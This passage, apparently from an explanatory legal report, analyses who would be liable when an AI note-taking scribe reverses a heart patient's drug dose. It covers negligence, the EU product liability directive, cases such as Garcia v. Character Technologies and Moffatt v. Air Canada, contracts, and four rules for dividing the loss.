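In a negligence claim, the patient must show that the defendant owed him a duty of care, was careless, and injured him as a result. The evidence he needs is spread among the parties in the chain.

| Defendant | What the patient would have to show | Who holds the main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | A reasonably careful doctor would have caught the error | Clinic and note-taking firm: the recording, draft and signed note |
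| Clinic | It must answer for the doctor as her employer, or it gave her too little time or training | Clinic: rotas, training records, audits |
| Note-taking firm | It left out a reasonable precaution, such as a dose check | The firm: system prompt, tests, complaints from other clinics |
| Host | A filter or a change to its service caused the error | Host: logs, if it kept any |
| Model developer | It owed a duty to patients it never dealt with, and carelessly released a model that makes such errors | Developer: training and test records |

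The doctor is the easiest person to sue, because she clearly owed the patient a duty and she signed the note. If the clinic employs her, it will usually have to pay for her mistake, so the patient's lawyer would probably start there.

The claim is harder to make against companies further upstream. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that people's legal responsibility for the failure of a machine they use depends on whether they could foresee the risk and what precautions they took. The paper also cites an argument that many, perhaps most, AI errors are unforeseeable unless someone can explain how the system works. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter view, arguing that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. Doctors have already published examples of AI scribes garbling drug names, so a company that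 sells one could hardly call a wrong dose unforeseeable.

But it is easier to foresee an error than to know how to prevent it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) notes that a negligence claimant has to prove what the defendant should have done differently. In a model with billions of parameters, nobody can trace one wrong word to one bad decision in training. The patient has a better chance against the note-taking firm, because a dose check is an ordinary precaution that an expert witness could explain in a few minutes.

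### The new European product rules

If the accident happened at the Dutch heart clinic instead, the patient might have an easier claim. Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that anyone was careless. English law still follows Europe's older product rules, and it is less clear that those cover software on its own.

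According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A scribe already on sale stays under the older rules, although an update that substantially changes it would probably bring it under the new ones. Each country has to write the directive into its own law, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament.

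The directive expressly counts software as a product, whether customers install it or use it through the cloud. It does not count information as a product, so the publisher of an e-book that gives a wrong dose is not liable under these rules. The note-taking firm might argue that a draft note is also only information. That argument would probably fail, because the patient's complaint is about software that reversed the meaning of an instruction, and the directive's introductory text treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

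The firm is the manufacturer of the scribe. The model is probably a component, since that term covers software and any digital service the product needs to work. A component's maker is liable if a defect in the component made the finished product defective. A host that runs the model or filters its answers might also count as a component maker, even though the AI Act has no category for hosts.

The clinic is normally a user. But a hospital in the EU that built its own scribe, as Singapore General Hospital did, would count as a manufacturer. So would a firm that substantially modified someone else's product outside the original maker's control and then supplied it. If the note-taking firm built on an open-source model released outside any commercial activity, the firm, not the model's developer, would be liable for the model's defects. Courts may have to decide whether a free release by a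 large company counts as non-commercial.

### What counts as a defect, and how to prove it

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Warnings do not make a defective product safe, so the firm can't escape liability by displaying "check every note" on the screen. Makers must also allow for foreseeable lapses, including those of an inattentive user. This helps the patient a good deal, because the firm's obvious defence is that the doctor should have read the draft.

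The firm's better defence is that every scribe makes some mistakes and everybody knows it. The directive sets no acceptable error rate, so a court would have to decide whether the public can expect a scribe never to reverse a dose, or only to do so rarely.

The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive helps him in two ways. First, once he has shown enough to make his claim plausible, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence and, where necessary, to present it in a form he can understand. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

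This power covers only evidence that a defendant has. National law decides what a claimant can get from companies he isn't suing. The claimant therefore has a reason to sue the developer and the host along with the firm, if only to see their records. If the host deleted the traffic under an agreement not to retain data, it may have nothing to disclose.

The directive also lets courts presume certain facts. A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

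- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the defect is established and the injury is typical of it, the court must presume that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and does not have to explain how the model works. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions.

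If the doctor says "lower" on the recording but the draft has "raise", a court might well find an obvious malfunction. Without the recording, the case is much weaker. The presumption about safety rules will also cover fewer rules until the AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems begin, although medical device rules may already apply to some scribes.

### Several defendants, one patient

As a component maker, the model developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions the product's manufacturer gave it. The developer could argue that the model wrote the dose correctly when asked plainly, and that the firm's system prompt caused the error. Both companies can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes that defence.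 But the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from a software update within the manufacturer's control.

If the firm and the developer are both liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either (joint and several liability). The doctor's carelessness doesn't reduce what they owe, and no contract can limit their liability to the patient. Whichever company pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law (recourse).

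Under the directive, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree in advance not to seek recourse from that company. This would help the note-taking firm if a large medical records company built the scribe into its own system, but not in the usual arrangement, where the small firm assembles the product and the large company supplies the component.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used purely for work, and loss of private data. Only people can claim, not companies. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that socialist and green members of the European Parliament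 want new rules, while a leading centre-right member thinks the AI Act is enough. Some of the concern is about harm during testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over who is responsible before a system is on sale, when rules about marketed products are of little use.

### Component makers in American courts

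American law also holds some component makers liable. The fullest discussion of this for AI so far is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Under the rule the court applied, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into the product, and the combination was defective and caused the harm.

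Ordinary cooperation does not meet the second test. In an earlier case, a court held that working with the carmaker Saturn to design seats for its cars was not enough. A model developer that sells the same API to everybody is probably not liable under this part of the rule, but one whose engineers helped the note-taking firm adapt the model for heart patients would be more likely to be liable. The rule may therefore discourage developers from helping customers make their products safer.

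Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which had built the Character.AI app and its model, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had become deeply attached to the app's chatbots. She also sued Google, where the company's founders had worked on language models. She alleged that Google had contributed technology and intellectual property, and had supplied the cloud computing the app needed to run. Google denied this. According to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025), its spokesman said Google had not created the app "or any component part of it".

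In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Conway held that Garcia's allegations would support claims against Google both as a component maker and for knowingly helping Character Technologies to do wrong. The claim of knowing help required actual knowledge of the wrong, and Garcia relied on internal Google research into the dangers of its models. Conway also distinguished the services Google allegedly tailored to one sophisticated customer from services that anyone can use. A host that rents the same model to thousands of firms therefore has a stronger defense to the claim of knowing help than Google had.

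Conway treated the app as a product where the complaint was about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where it was about the ideas the chatbots expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the American Constitution. The distinction between design and ideas would complicate the patient's case, because a missing dose check is clearly a design fault but a wrong sentence in a note looks more like content.

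Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the ruling as confirmation that courts are extending this focus on design from social media to AI systems. But the ruling is an early one from a single trial court, and other courts do not have to follow it.

### What four cases have decided

Blycha and colleagues cite three other cases that involve different layers. Only one of the four cases in the table has produced a judgment on who was responsible.

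| Case | Defendant's place in the chain | Stage | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Developer of both app and model; Google as alleged supplier | Ruling in May 2025 that most claims could proceed; later settled | No finding that either company was liable |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Deployer of a customer-service chatbot | Decided by a Canadian tribunal in 2024 | The airline was responsible for what its chatbot told a customer |
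| Mobley v. Workday | Vendor of software that screens job applicants | Ruling in July 2024 that a claim could proceed | No finding of discrimination or liability in that ruling |
| California v. OpenAI | Model developer | Filed on 16 November 2026 | Nothing yet; the claims are allegations |

The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. By the same reasoning, the clinic couldn't tell the patient to blame the AI. But the case was about money a customer lost by relying on wrong information, and the tribunal did not decide whether the chatbot's supplier should share the cost.

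In the Workday case, the judge accepted that a vendor could be liable as the agent of the employers that used its software to screen applicants. The ruling only allowed the claim to continue, although Hilbert says the company was held liable. Beyond hiring, a vendor may also take on some of a customer's legal duties if the customer hands over part of its job to the vendor's software. The injured roofer needs this argument less than a rejected job applicant does, because he can already bring a product or negligence claim.

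California's suit against OpenAI concerns the developer's own conduct, with no application or deployer between it and the alleged harm. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled people about safety. The suit followed several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face in July 2026. Even if California wins, the judgment may do little to clarify who is liable when another firm has built a model into a medical product.

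### How contracts move the cost

Once the patient has won, the companies will turn to their contracts. A supplier's terms may cap what it owes a customer or exclude some losses, and may include an indemnity, which is a promise by one party to cover another's losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses caused by its AI agent, and the new European directive would not change this because it doesn't cover lost money.

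In a hypothetical example, a court awards the patient €400,000. The note-taking firm has €100,000 of insurance cover and €50,000 of its own. Its contract with the model developer excludes any claim over injuries to patients. If the firm alone is liable, the patient gets €150,000, the firm closes, and the other clinics lose their note-taking service.

If the model was also defective, the patient could collect the full €400,000 from the developer under the directive, because the contract does not bind him. If the firm had promised to indemnify the developer against all claims involving the scribe, the developer could then try to recover the whole amount from the firm. National law would decide whether that promise was enforceable. Even if it was, the developer would recover at most the €150,000 the firm could pay and would lose the rest.

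Application developers can run out of money. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and put itself up for sale under court supervision. It had faced several lawsuits over the deaths of young users, but it had also struggled to earn enough money. People with claims against a bankrupt company usually have to wait with its other creditors and may receive only part of what they are owed. A claim against a supplier that can pay is then worth much more to them, even if their case against the developer is clearer.

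A clinic can protect itself by asking for proof of insurance before it buys an AI product. But if insurers won't cover these products at a reasonable price, this requirement could leave the market to large companies. Blycha and colleagues fear a similar result if legislators make everyone who deploys an AI agent strictly liable before there is a practical way to manage and insure the risk. The Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance when it reviews the European directive, but the first review is not due until about 2030.

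### Four rules for dividing the loss

Suppose the error had several causes, as in the earlier example, where an update changed the format of drug names and silently disabled the firm's dose checker. The table applies four rules to the €400,000 award, assuming that the firm can still pay only €150,000 and that no contract changes the result.

| Rule | Firm pays | Developer pays | Clinic pays | Patient goes without |
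|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm pays alone, as the party that could have avoided the harm most cheaply | €150,000 | Nothing | Nothing | €250,000 |
| Separate shares: firm 50%, developer 25%, clinic 25% | €150,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 | €50,000 |
| Joint liability with the same shares; the others split what the firm can't pay | €150,000 | €125,000 | €125,000 | Nothing |
| Pooled fund | A levy | A levy | A levy | Nothing, if the fund has enough money |

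The first rule, which comes from the economics of law, is that the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost should pay for it. Scholars call this party the least-cost avoider. Making it pay gives it a reason to take the cheapest effective precaution. If a reliable dose check costs the firm €20,000 a year, and an equally good fix to the model costs the developer €500,000, the firm should pay for the harm.

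But the answer changes if 100 scribe makers use the same model. Separate dose checks would cost €2 million a year in total, four times as much as fixing the model once. With fewer than 25 scribe makers, the dose checks would be cheaper. A judge who sees only one accident can't easily find these figures. The cheapest precaution may also need two parties, such as a developer that gives notice of updates and a firm that tests them. And the rule does little for the patient when the least-cost avoider is nearly broke.

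Hilbert prefers to divide liability according to each party's contribution. The framework starts with the people who chose the model's objective and ends with those who use and supervise it. At each stage, a court asks whether the party's decision contributed to the harm, whether the harm was foreseeable, and how much responsibility the party bears. A party is more responsible the more specifically it intended the output. Nobody intended to raise the nebivolol dose, so a court would have to rely mainly on what each party knew or should have known.

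The usual objection is that the causes can't be separated because each was necessary for the harm, as in the hiring example. If the new format is harmless while the checker works, and the checker's weakness is harmless while the format stays the same, then whichever change a court counts second seems to have created all of the danger. The court can't decide from evidence alone which to count first.

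Hilbert replies that courts have never measured shares of fault exactly. They look at how much each decision raised the risk of a foreseeable kind of harm, then divide the cost according to a rule. Where the contributions can't be separated, the parties can be jointly liable. This is a good answer to the claim that the law can't cope, but it means that the 50%, 25% and 25% in the table would be a judgement about fairness rather than a finding about what happened.

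Joint liability therefore seems the best of the four rules for the patient. He doesn't have to work out the shares or bear the risk that the firm can't pay. Hilbert points to Superfund, the American law on cleaning up polluted sites, which makes polluting companies prove that their share is smaller. The same approach would suit the nebivolol case, because the developer and the firm have the technical records and the patient doesn't.

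Joint liability creates some unfairness among the defendants. In the example, the developer pays €25,000 more than its share because its customer had too little insurance. The developer might respond by refusing small customers or making them buy more insurance. Joint liability applies only if more than one party is liable. If the model met reasonable expectations and only the dose checker was defective, the directive gives the patient no claim against the developer.

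A pooled fund could pay him without a finding of fault. The United States taxes each vaccine dose to compensate people who may have been injured by one, and Hilbert reports that about 60% of the awards come from settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury. Nuclear operators likewise contribute to a common fund. The European directive allows governments to use or create compensation schemes for people who get nothing because the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists. If scribes wrote 50 million notes a year in one country, a levy of two cents a note would raise €1 million, enough for two and a half awards like this one.

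Hilbert sees such funds as a supplement to lawsuits rather than a replacement. A flat levy costs careless and careful firms the same amount per note, so it gives them no reason to improve their dose checkers. The fund could charge more to firms with a bad record, but someone would then have to decide which firm had caused each injury.
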